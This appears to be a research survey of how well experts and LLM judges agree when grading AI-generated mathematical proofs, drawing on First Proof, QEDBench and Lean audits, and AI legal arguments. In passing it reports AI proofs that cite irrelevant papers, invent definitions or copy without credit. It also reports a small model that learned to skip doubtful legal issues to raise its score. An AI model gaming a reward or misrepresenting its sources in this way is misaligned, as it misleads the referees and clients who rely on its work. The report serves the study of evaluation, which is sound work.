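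The overall match rate doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three inexpensive open models on all of IMO-GradingBench, counting 6 or 7 points as a pass. The table compares his results with those of Gonzalez and colleagues. "Flawed" means the experts failed the proof. Some percentages are calculated from published pass rates, precision and recall.

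| LLM judge | Collection | Flawed proofs it passed | Sound proofs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | QEDBench | 75% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | QEDBench | 40% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | QEDBench | 38% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | IMO-GradingBench | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IMO-GradingBench | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | IMO-GradingBench | 10% | 19% |
| Pass only if Gemma, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 all agree | IMO-GradingBench | 7% | 22% |

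Most of these judges are too lenient, but not all. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of QEDBench's proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, but these rates are close because the model's errors partly cancelled out. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed.

The lower rates of leniency on IMO-GradingBench don't prove that Grayzel's judges are better, because they had a reference solution and about half of the benchmark's proofs are mostly or completely wrong, which makes them easier to reject than QEDBench's near misses. Evidence on whether reference solutions help is mixed. Dekoninck and colleagues found that supplying one changed GPT-5's match rate from 89.3% to 89.0%, but Grayzel cites other work in which cheap judges without a reference solution trailed the best models by about 10%.

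With one, the cheap judges were about as accurate as more expensive models. On a sample of 200 solutions, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human verdict about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at $0.0016 per proof instead of $0.16. Requiring all three cheap judges to pass a proof made a pass more reliable, but experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

Leniency also varies by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because experts accept familiar steps in standard integrals without a full derivation. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave somewhat higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical notation (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro showed no clear effect. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation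 with the experts barely changed under a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems (0.67 instead of 0.69).

In the October 2026 study, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on the full 0 to 7 scale, and none agreed with the human grades as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. The models did better when a program made them argue for each possible score and then judge the arguments, which raised weighted kappa by 26.4% over an earlier automatic grader. The models' shortfall is compatible with GPT-5's good results on the Open Proof Corpus, because choosing between 3 and 4 points requires a judge to find a flaw and also decide how serious it is.

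### The expertise each level needs

Marking homework takes someone who knows the course well enough to tell which results the class may assume, usually a more advanced student. Partly for this reason, QEDBench has two rubrics for each problem. One permits standard graduate-level theorems, and the other penalises their use without a derivation. A specialist who has never taught the course could easily be too generous.

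School olympiad proofs use little advanced theory, but they depend on tricks and case distinctions that many people with mathematics degrees have never practised. Contest experience is therefore a more relevant qualification for grading them than a degree, and Dekoninck and colleagues recruited judges on that basis. Contest experience has limits as a qualification, though, and they did not assign undergraduate problems to some of the same judges.

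Graders need doctoral-level training in a proof's subject to assess work at upper-undergraduate level and beyond. A mathematician who specialises in analysis can tell at once whether an omitted step in a contour integral is routine, but may not notice that a graph theory proof relies on an unstated assumption that the graph is connected.

Confirming a fault that someone else has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. Shao and colleagues relied on this when they asked people to review the verifier's criticisms. It may allow less specialised graders to do part of the work, though they would still miss any flaw the verifier missed. Graders are also helped by an official solution, which most contest and textbook problems have, unlike new research.

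## What changes when the proof is new research?

A new research proof usually has no official solution or marking scheme, and few people may know its subject well enough to check it. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, has tested AI systems on such research problems three times in 2026, and its records show in unusual detail how experts judge the results.

### February: proofs that nobody graded

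In the first batch of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had proofs of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted until 13 February while anyone who wished tried the questions with an AI. They set no formal grading scheme. A human expert has to judge each answer, because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples and comparing an answer with the known one isn't enough.

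Without grades, people disagreed about how well the systems had done. OpenAI first said that five of its proofs were probably correct, then raised the number to six, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the systems together solved at least six problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the total at "maybe eight" and said that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. He said that they sometimes cite a result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Moskowitz reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible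 to check.

### June: 30 referees and 39 solutions

The organisers ran the second batch themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. The harnesses came from UCLA, Princeton, and a joint team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University (ProofCouncil). Each system attempted ten problems, but ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

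The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees who were experts in its field. The referees were to give most weight to correctness. They could ask each other for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then used the referees' reports to choose one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
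|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are stylistic | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that can readily be corrected | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Seventeen solutions received one of the top two verdicts, which counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Nine of the 19 rejected solutions came from the Princeton system, whose developers reported that software faults had corrupted its run.

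Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knows the field repairing the error. The revision was minor if the referee would trust the repair without checking it, and major otherwise. A comprehensible and correct solution had to be rated minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 shows how experts can disagree under these rules. The problem is about matroids, structures that describe independence both among vectors and among the edges of a network. A matroid's flats are roughly like the lines and planes inside a larger space. In some matroids, every flat has a partner, and larger flats have smaller partners. The problem is whether this reversal extends to a much bigger family of geometric objects, and it does. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set the problem, had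 predicted that a good AI system would probably find the right construction but might well fail to verify it.

The crucial step in ProofCouncil's solution was a claim, presented as a known fact, that one of its equations always describes objects of the required kind. The solution cited two papers for this, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees concluded that the claim isn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas, but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They then debated whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected it.

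The referees agreed on what was wrong with the proof but were unsure how hard it would be to repair, and the choice between major revisions and rejection depends on that difficulty. A referee could reasonably ask for major revisions if they thought the missing fact could be proved in a few weeks, or reject the paper if they saw no way to prove it. The disagreement over the verdict would not affect a model trained on pass or fail, because both verdicts are fails, but it would matter if the reward gave partial credit for major revisions.

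The referees disagreed less about ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1. One called it essentially flawless apart from a misleading summary in the middle, and the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. Neither disagreement was about whether the answer should pass. However, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that some answers were borderline, and gave ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven". The referees also worked in the same place and talked to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

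### The time it takes

The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. If all 30 worked eight hours on both days and did all their refereeing there, they would have spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. With two or three referees per solution, one reading would have taken four to six hours. These are rough estimates, since the referees may have spent part of the meeting on other things or finished their reports later. They also had an advantage over a journal's referees, because each read several solutions to the same problem and they could compare the AI's arguments with the authors' own solution.

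Even so, 12 hours is about 16 times the 45 minutes of expert time per proof in QEDBench, the collection of university-level proofs. At $90 an hour, the median rate for mathematics and science raters, 12 hours would cost about $1,100. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117, so checking one would cost more than 90 times as much as generating it. The harnesses cost more to run, about $480 a solution for UCLA's, but still less than the referees would cost at that rate.

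Some correct proofs also took a long time to read, as wrong ones did. Moskowitz reports that some were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described the grading to Scientific American as "painful, thankless". Journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof, although much of that is probably waiting.

### Where the hard step should be

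The referees repeatedly criticised solutions for covering the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but rushing the hardest step, often with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that doesn't contain the claimed result. UCLA's solution to Problem 9 included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 covered easy material at length but gave the most crucial step only one vague paragraph, with citations to important works unrelated to the claim.

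*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the same pattern and suggests why it causes trouble for readers. When a person writes a proof, the difficult parts tend to leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. A polished AI proof can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so a referee used to human proofs may look for errors in the wrong places. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of failure, in which a proof is sound but worthless because it interprets the problem in a way that makes the problem trivial.

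A general mathematical education isn't enough to catch many of these faults. The table lists cases from the June reports in which the referee needed knowledge of a particular subfield.

| Subfield | The fault | What the referee had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | ChatGPT's solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the claim to be proved | The cited paper contains no such theorem |
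| Stochastic partial differential equations | ChatGPT's solution used a result as if it held everywhere | The result holds only almost everywhere, which leaves out the difficult cases |
| Discrete probability | ChatGPT's solution rested on an unproved lemma | A slightly weaker form of the lemma would settle a version of an open conjecture |
| Von Neumann algebras | The Princeton system's solution used an invented definition | The cited paper is older than the real definition |
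| Computability theory | UCLA's and ChatGPT's solutions were correct but omitted closely related work | Other mathematicians had published similar arguments |

The editors note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error about "almost everywhere". One referee wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand ProofCouncil's solution in von Neumann algebras, and that one of them would need two days to a week to fix it.

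Small subfields also make it hard to find referees with no stake in the matter. The people who set the problems suggested the referees. For Problem 2, about a mathematical version of a paper Möbius strip, one referee complained that a solution did not cite his own paper. The omitted paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem.

His complaint was justified. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Schwartz's published proof of a related result, and ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The editors write that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately, but under First Proof's rules the solution received minor revisions because the mathematics was right. A model trained only on these pass-or-fail verdicts would be rewarded for uncredited copying.

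### October: a wrong proof costs points

First Proof's third batch used human proofs of up to 12 pages and changed the scoring. According to *Third Batch* (First Proof, 2026), the referees rated correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5 for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the negative scores make the result reflect the burden of reading a wrong proof, and that a "correct" solution could still contain minor errors.

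Suppose, to simplify, that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system then raises its expected score only by submitting proofs that are more likely to be right than wrong. If wrong answers scored 0, submitting everything would never lower its score. Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five, so it would score 3 − 2 = 1. Another harness, MerLean, solved four. If it answered all ten, it would score 4 − 6 = −2, despite solving more problems than Siege, and it would have taken up twice as much of the referees' time.

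First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that every problem had at least one correct solution. Separate scores for citations and exposition show weaknesses that a count of correct solutions misses. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. First Proof says these systems have improved since June, but the problems and the scoring both changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into a single success rate.

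Some developers have replaced the referees with a language model. Jiang and colleagues report that their own harness, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems, including the metric geometry problem on which referees had rejected all four official solutions. A model graded nine of the proofs as complete, and the tenth pass was for a partial result. They acknowledge that such outcomes differ from expert validation. An LLM judge that accepts smooth passages without checking them would be especially likely to miss the fault that the June referees kept finding.

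### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean can replace most of a referee's reading if a person or a model writes the proof formally. Every step then has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed logical rules. If Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts every step, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, and the referee doesn't have to trust the author's care or reputation. A command called "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, so an auditor also has to confirm that no "sorry" remains and that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

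The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. For example, it is true that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If the translator leaves out "positive", the claim becomes false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean will certify a one-line disproof that is valid but refutes a different claim. Jiang and colleagues have their software check for changed domains, added hypotheses, omitted cases and weakened conclusions. They caution that this covers only the main statement, not every supporting lemma. A statement that looks right can also be wrong if one of its terms has an unusual definition.

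Checking a statement usually takes far less time than checking a proof. One of OpenAI's manuscripts from October claims a major advance on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A number theorist who reads Lean could compare those nine lines with the claimed theorem quite quickly. A theorem about newly defined objects would take longer, because the reader would also have to check the new definitions.

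Some research questions have no natural formal version. First Proof's Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a description of what they count. Lean could verify that a proposed description gives the right numbers, but not that it explains anything. The referees found ProofCouncil's answer the nicest of the four and thought two of the others were slightly unnatural.

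### Auditing OpenAI's manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments and later formalised the main results in Lean, while people prepared the manuscripts with a model's help. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews that their own volunteer project had gathered on the ten chapters by 27 August. Most contributors were mathematicians, and some stayed anonymous. Every chapter had at least one review, three had only one, and the 18 reviews did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Some reviewers worked through constants or lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure of the argument or at how well the text matched the Lean statement.

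The reviews report no confirmed serious error in any of the main results. This is encouraging, but several reviewers left difficult passages unchecked, and those could still contain errors. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they are not independent of the record they assess, because they organised the project and wrote some of the reviews.

Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew one of their own objections after looking at the typeset page. In the chapter on quantum games, a key condition concerned the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula referred to the probability of success instead. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had a counterexample, but it didn't apply to OpenAI's proof.

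Chapter 8 concerns a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other recommended major revisions, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Under First Proof's rules, the first recommendation would have counted as a pass and the second as a fail. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to average the two and describe the chapter's status as "verification incomplete". A training set that labels proofs only as correct or incorrect cannot record that status.

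Later research has supported some of the ten results without anyone rereading the proofs line by line. One paper claims a stronger version of the theorems in Chapter 7, which concern how hard it is to find even an approximate solution to certain problems. If that paper is right and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker theorems follow from it. For Chapter 4, another researcher, working independently but also with help from an OpenAI model, found a pair of objects that refute a well-known conjecture. This supports OpenAI's claim that the conjecture is false, but not its stronger claim that there are infinitely many such objects.

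In October OpenAI released far more than any similar project could review. Leech and colleagues count 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, of which OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63%. About 42% come with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. At 12 hours each, the 722 manuscripts would take nearly 9,000 hours to referee, or about 37 working days for a group of 30. The real figure is probably much higher, since First Proof limited its June solutions to 12 pages.

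Some of the manuscripts also depend on each other. One addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have fractional solutions. It relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed, so a referee who found no fault in its 62 pages would still not know whether its conclusion was true.

The number of attempts matters as well. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. If the model wrote a wrong proof for every problem it couldn't solve, and OpenAI's checks missed 1% of these, about 37 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or a tenth. The actual share could be far lower, especially among results with a Lean proof. But a referee reviewing a manuscript without one can't treat its publication as strong evidence that it is right.

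### Correct but not necessarily interesting

First Proof's referees also judged whether solutions contained new ideas. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation, impressed all three of its referees. It used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3 was correct and partly new, but it missed a connection to a well-known conjecture that the problem's authors considered the main idea. Checking only the logic of the two proofs would have missed most of what made the Problem 5 proof more valuable.

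A proof can also be more important than it is original. Leech and colleagues say the zeta result would be unprecedented in significance if true, but report doubts about how original its methods are. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In the August audit, reviewers of Chapter 5 thought the proofs were very probably correct, but wanted a clearer account of which ideas were new. Checking a proof in Lean can't establish its novelty or importance, because these depend on what mathematicians already knew and what they want to know next.

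Tao argues that a verified proof is only one of the goals of problem-solving. Other mathematicians also have to understand the result, accept it as worth having and eventually work it into the standard theory of their subject. He thinks AI tools could screen out papers with missing citations or incoherent writing, but that journals would still need human referees. A website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for.

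First Proof doesn't test how well AI systems choose what to prove. In their June report, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting new conjectures. According to Moskowitz, Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, said that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and that one was really good.

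## How far do lawyers agree on a legal argument?

Lawyers agree closely when they compare an argument with a statute or a court's written answer, but much less when they judge how good the argument is. Law has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so raters have to use their judgement for anything they can't look up.

### What a lawyer checks

A lawyer who reads an argument checks whether the statutes and earlier cases it relies on exist and are described accurately, whether it covers the issues that matter, whether it applies the law correctly to the facts, and whether it would persuade a judge or an opponent.

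*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UK law. A neighbour has repeatedly failed to get planning permission to replace a house, and now seems about to knock it down "accidentally" with a hired digger. A lawyer advised that demolition needs planning permission under section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and that going ahead without it can lead to enforcement action. A language model's advice was that the demolition is illegal under section 196 of the same Act, which it described as a ban on demolition without consent in conservation areas.

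| What to check | Question in this example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Does section 196 ban demolition in conservation areas? | The Act itself: section 196 is about appeals, and the offence is in section 196D |
| Issues | Is the house listed? Does the general permission for some demolitions cover it? Can anyone stop the digger today? | A checklist, if somebody has written one, and otherwise knowledge of planning law |
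| Application | Does a rule for conservation areas apply to this house? | The facts, which mention no conservation area, and the rater's judgement |
| Persuasion | Would a council officer or a judge act on this argument? | Judgement, helped by experience of such officers and judges |

Anyone who can find the Act can spot the wrong section number within minutes, but there is nowhere to look up whether a judge would order the neighbour to stop.

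### When the answer is at hand

Raters agree well when they are given the right answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. They had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and their kappa was 0.88. The task didn't need specialised legal expertise.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) used court judgments as the answers for longer arguments. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, and a language model turned each one into a tree of issues. In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurance company for payment after a death. Whether the company must pay depends on whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. For each issue, the tree records a party's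 argument and the court's conclusion.

The AI system being tested gets the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. It earns 5 points if the order is exactly right, up to 2 for mentioning the issues in the tree and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. If a tree has four issues below the main claim, an answer that gets the order right, mentions three of the issues and reaches the court's conclusions on two of them scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8 out of 10.

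To test these rubrics, Lee and colleagues hired seven licensed Korean lawyers and divided them into two groups that could not communicate. Both groups rated the same answers to 44 problems, which contained 300 issues in total. For each issue, a lawyer recorded whether the answer covered it and whether its conclusion matched the court's. Agreement on the resulting scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87, well above the usual threshold of 0.67.

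That is high agreement, but on a narrow task. The lawyers didn't have to find the issues or decide them, because the court had already done both. Half the points also depend on whether the predicted order matches the real one. Alpha was calculated from squared differences, so in the example with four issues, a disagreement about the order would count 44 times as much as one about a single conclusion.

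Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which a judge has discretion, such as those about compensation for pain and suffering or the division of blame between the parties. Lawyers would probably disagree more about these. Lee and colleagues left out the accuracy of citations too, because many precedents can support the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that supported one rule about debtors who give away property, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. A rater who marked citations as wrong whenever they didn't appear in the judgment would have penalised good arguments.

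Written answers are fairly quick to rate. The lawyers worked for 12.78 hours in total at about $187 an hour, or roughly nine minutes and $27 per answer.

When the researchers trained a small model on these scores, it predicted orders and decided issues more accurately but mentioned fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid doubtful issues, because a wrong conclusion on a minor issue can lead to a wrong conclusion on a larger one. Leaving out doubtful issues could hurt a client, since one of them may win the case.

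Lawyers can disagree about which facts support a charge even when the outcome is known. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) collected Indian criminal cases in which the court had upheld a charge under one of seven sections of the penal code, such as those on murder or cheating. Two postgraduate legal experts independently highlighted the facts that made the section apply. Their highlights overlapped by 0.79 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, but about 37% of cases went to a senior expert because the overlap was below 0.75. The score measures shared wording, so in some of those cases the two experts may have chosen different sentences that made the same legal point. In a trial with 50 pairs of highlights, however, the senior expert thought that 90% of those below 0.75 did need a decision.

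### False authorities and good marks

Raters who mark an argument as a whole may give little weight to false authorities. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three language models, all now old, on 21 essay questions. Each model answered each question in three ways. Seven members of a university law faculty marked the 189 answers out of 100. Like the real examiners, they considered the issues, legal analysis, application to the facts, structure and writing. The average mark was 25.6.

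A law school graduate then looked up every reference and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws and 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents were false or misquoted. Without sample answers in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 made about 11 false references per answer and got an average mark of 29.8, while GPT-4o made fewer than one per answer and got 16.2. The o3 answers may well have been better in other ways, since they also contained far more correct references. But the markers mentioned invented sources only seven times in their comments on o3's 63 answers, which contained 539 false references. Comments were optional, so the markers may have noticed more than they wrote down.

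Courts take invented cases more seriously. Schneiders and colleagues recount the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which the judge rebuked a lawyer for wasting the court's time with invented precedents. A developer who wants a model to stop inventing cases therefore needs a separate check of the references, which a junior lawyer can do.

The bar examination study can't show how far lawyers agree, because each subject had only one marker. The average mark was about 37 in constitutional law and 9 in civil law. The models may have been worse at civil law, or the civil law marker may have been stricter. A second marker on even a sample of answers would have helped to separate these explanations. Comparisons between models are safer, because the same person marked all the models in each subject.

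### When nearly every argument scores well

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) studied recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court assesses such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court would find a violation.

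Three senior law students trained in this court's case law rated 60 of the model's assessments, covering 22 cases. They could see the court's own assessment. For each step, they recorded whether it was present and scored how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5.

Any two students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but kappa was only 0.14. Raina and colleagues treat this as a case of the kappa paradox, but the published figures imply that only about 13 of the 720 labels were "absent" and that the three students never all marked the same step absent. There were too few missing steps to measure how well the students noticed them.

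The students' scores for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Most scores were 4 or 5, so two scores could easily fall within a point of each other by chance. All three students still ranked the researchers' three prompts in the same order, with an expert's step-by-step instructions first. Ratings like these can show which prompt works better on average, but they are too noisy to use for deciding which of two arguments a model should be rewarded for.

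Three LLM judges agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The correlations are low partly because the students' ratings are noisy. If the students' alpha roughly estimates one student's reliability, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the average of three students at only about 0.48.

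Some developers use language models in place of lawyers to label legal answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used one model to label 2,400 answers and compared its labels with those of three other models. The labels mostly matched, but the models may share tendencies that a lawyer would reject.

Scores were also mostly high in other legal studies. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored legal issues that a model had extracted from judgments. They gave the same score to 64% to 100% of 28 issues, depending on the criterion. The experts in *LP-Eval* (2026) gave most legal propositions the highest of three ratings, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.96. Neither result shows whether the raters would recognise a bad argument.

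Raters who compare two arguments can't give both top marks. For *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three people with legal training compared 500 pairs of anonymous arguments for helpfulness and factual correctness. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.615, a little below the usual threshold. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between lawyers on correctness rose by 11% when they judged an answer point by point instead of as a whole. Agreement also depends on the criterion, and the researchers describe another of theirs as "notoriously subjective" in law, with no industry-wide standard.

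### Reading the same opinion differently

Lawyers who agree on the facts and the statute can still disagree about what kind of argument they are reading. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the court and one dissent. Three annotators with training in legal theory answered 14 questions about each of the 220 opinions, such as whether it follows a law's text or its purpose, and whether it treats everyone the same or allows different treatment to correct a disadvantage. They could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say".

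Two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.474. Agreement ranged from 50.8%, on the kind of equality an opinion favours, to 81.2%. The five questions with the most agreement included text versus purpose, strict rules versus practical consequences, and whether judges should show restraint. Judges often state their position on these openly, but they may never state their view of equality, so the annotators have to infer it.

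The annotators were a graduate and two students. Experienced constitutional lawyers might agree more, or they might agree less because they have had longer to develop firm views. Zheng and colleagues kept all three labels instead of a single official answer because they regard the task as partly subjective. For training, this is better than a majority vote, which would make a two-to-one split look like a settled answer.

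Raters answer these questions by describing an argument, not by judging its quality, but the same differences probably affect ratings of quality too. A lawyer who thinks that courts should follow the text will find an argument from a law's purpose weaker, however well it is written. Two competent lawyers who disagree on this point may therefore give a model opposite preferences to learn from.

### Is a court's decision a fair test?

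Training a model on court decisions would avoid these disagreements. Courts decide many thousands of cases, judges are independent of the AI developer, and clients hire lawyers largely to win. A judge also considers the other side's arguments, which a rater may never see.

The LEGIT results give this approach some support. Answers that covered more of the issues and resolved them correctly were much more likely to predict the court's order. However, the issues came from the same judgment as the order, and in most judgments the order follows from the issues. The test therefore measured how well an argument matched the court's reasoning. An argument that could have won on a different ground would have scored badly.

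Raina and colleagues found almost no relation between ratings and outcomes. Assessments with a correct prediction averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness and those with a wrong one averaged 4.20, with a correlation of 0.08. With 60 assessments and such noisy ratings, the study could easily have missed a modest relation. But it did show that a model can easily predict outcomes without good reasons. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right that often. GPT-5.4 was right 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt.

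Raina and colleagues argue that sound reasoning matters more than a correct prediction, because reasoning is what makes a court's power legitimate. They add that a good argument can lead to a wrong prediction because the case is ambiguous or information is missing. In a Turkish case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, the parties told the court that they didn't dispute the legal basis for the restriction. The model never received their submissions and spent much of its effort on that point. The Turkish courts had also disagreed about the restriction. A lower court found it unlawful, and the Constitutional Court overturned that decision.

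A program can also make accurate predictions on grounds that a legal expert would reject. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a program that predicted violations fairly well from the facts of human rights cases (an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1). They used two automatic methods to extract the passages that had most influenced its predictions. For each of ten cases, a legal expert judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. The answer to both questions was no in nine cases with one method and in seven with the other.

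Many of the extracts were fragments, such as a section number or a date on its own, and the expert saw no other text. The result therefore counts against the extraction methods at least as much as against the program's reasons. A second expert had also chosen passages by hand, and these were usually whole paragraphs that told the story in order. Only one expert rated the extracts, so the "disagreement" in the title is between experts and machines, and the study gives no figure for agreement between lawyers. Four experts had needed twelve trial cases to agree on rating guidelines, partly because they first had to define when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

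Dissenting opinions are perhaps the clearest reason not to judge a legal argument by whether it won. In each of the 110 Supreme Court cases, a justice wrote a serious argument for the losing side, and judging by outcome would make every one of these dissents a bad argument. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only justice to argue that the US Constitution forbade segregated railway carriages. In 1954, the same court unanimously rejected segregated schools.

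The result also depends on who the judge is. Zheng and colleagues asked ten language models to predict how an unnamed justice would answer the main legal question in a case. When the models received a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, based on earlier opinions, their accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. Without a profile, their answers matched the court's decision in 91% of cases, probably because they remembered many of the decisions. A model's success at predicting published cases may therefore reflect memory.

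Court decisions seem most useful as a training signal when the law leaves the judge little choice and a developer can average over many cases. They are a poor label for a single argument, since a strong argument for a weak case usually loses. Moot courts would be a fairer test of persuasion because several judges could hear the same case argued in different ways, which real courts almost never allow.

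### What lay people prefer

Most people who ask a chatbot for legal advice aren't lawyers, and many chatbots collect their users' ratings. Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 UK residents to test how non-lawyers respond to legal advice. In one, 100 people read advice on traffic, planning and property law and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they were to act on it. Half knew whether a lawyer or a language model had written each piece. Those who didn't know were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people gave the same result.

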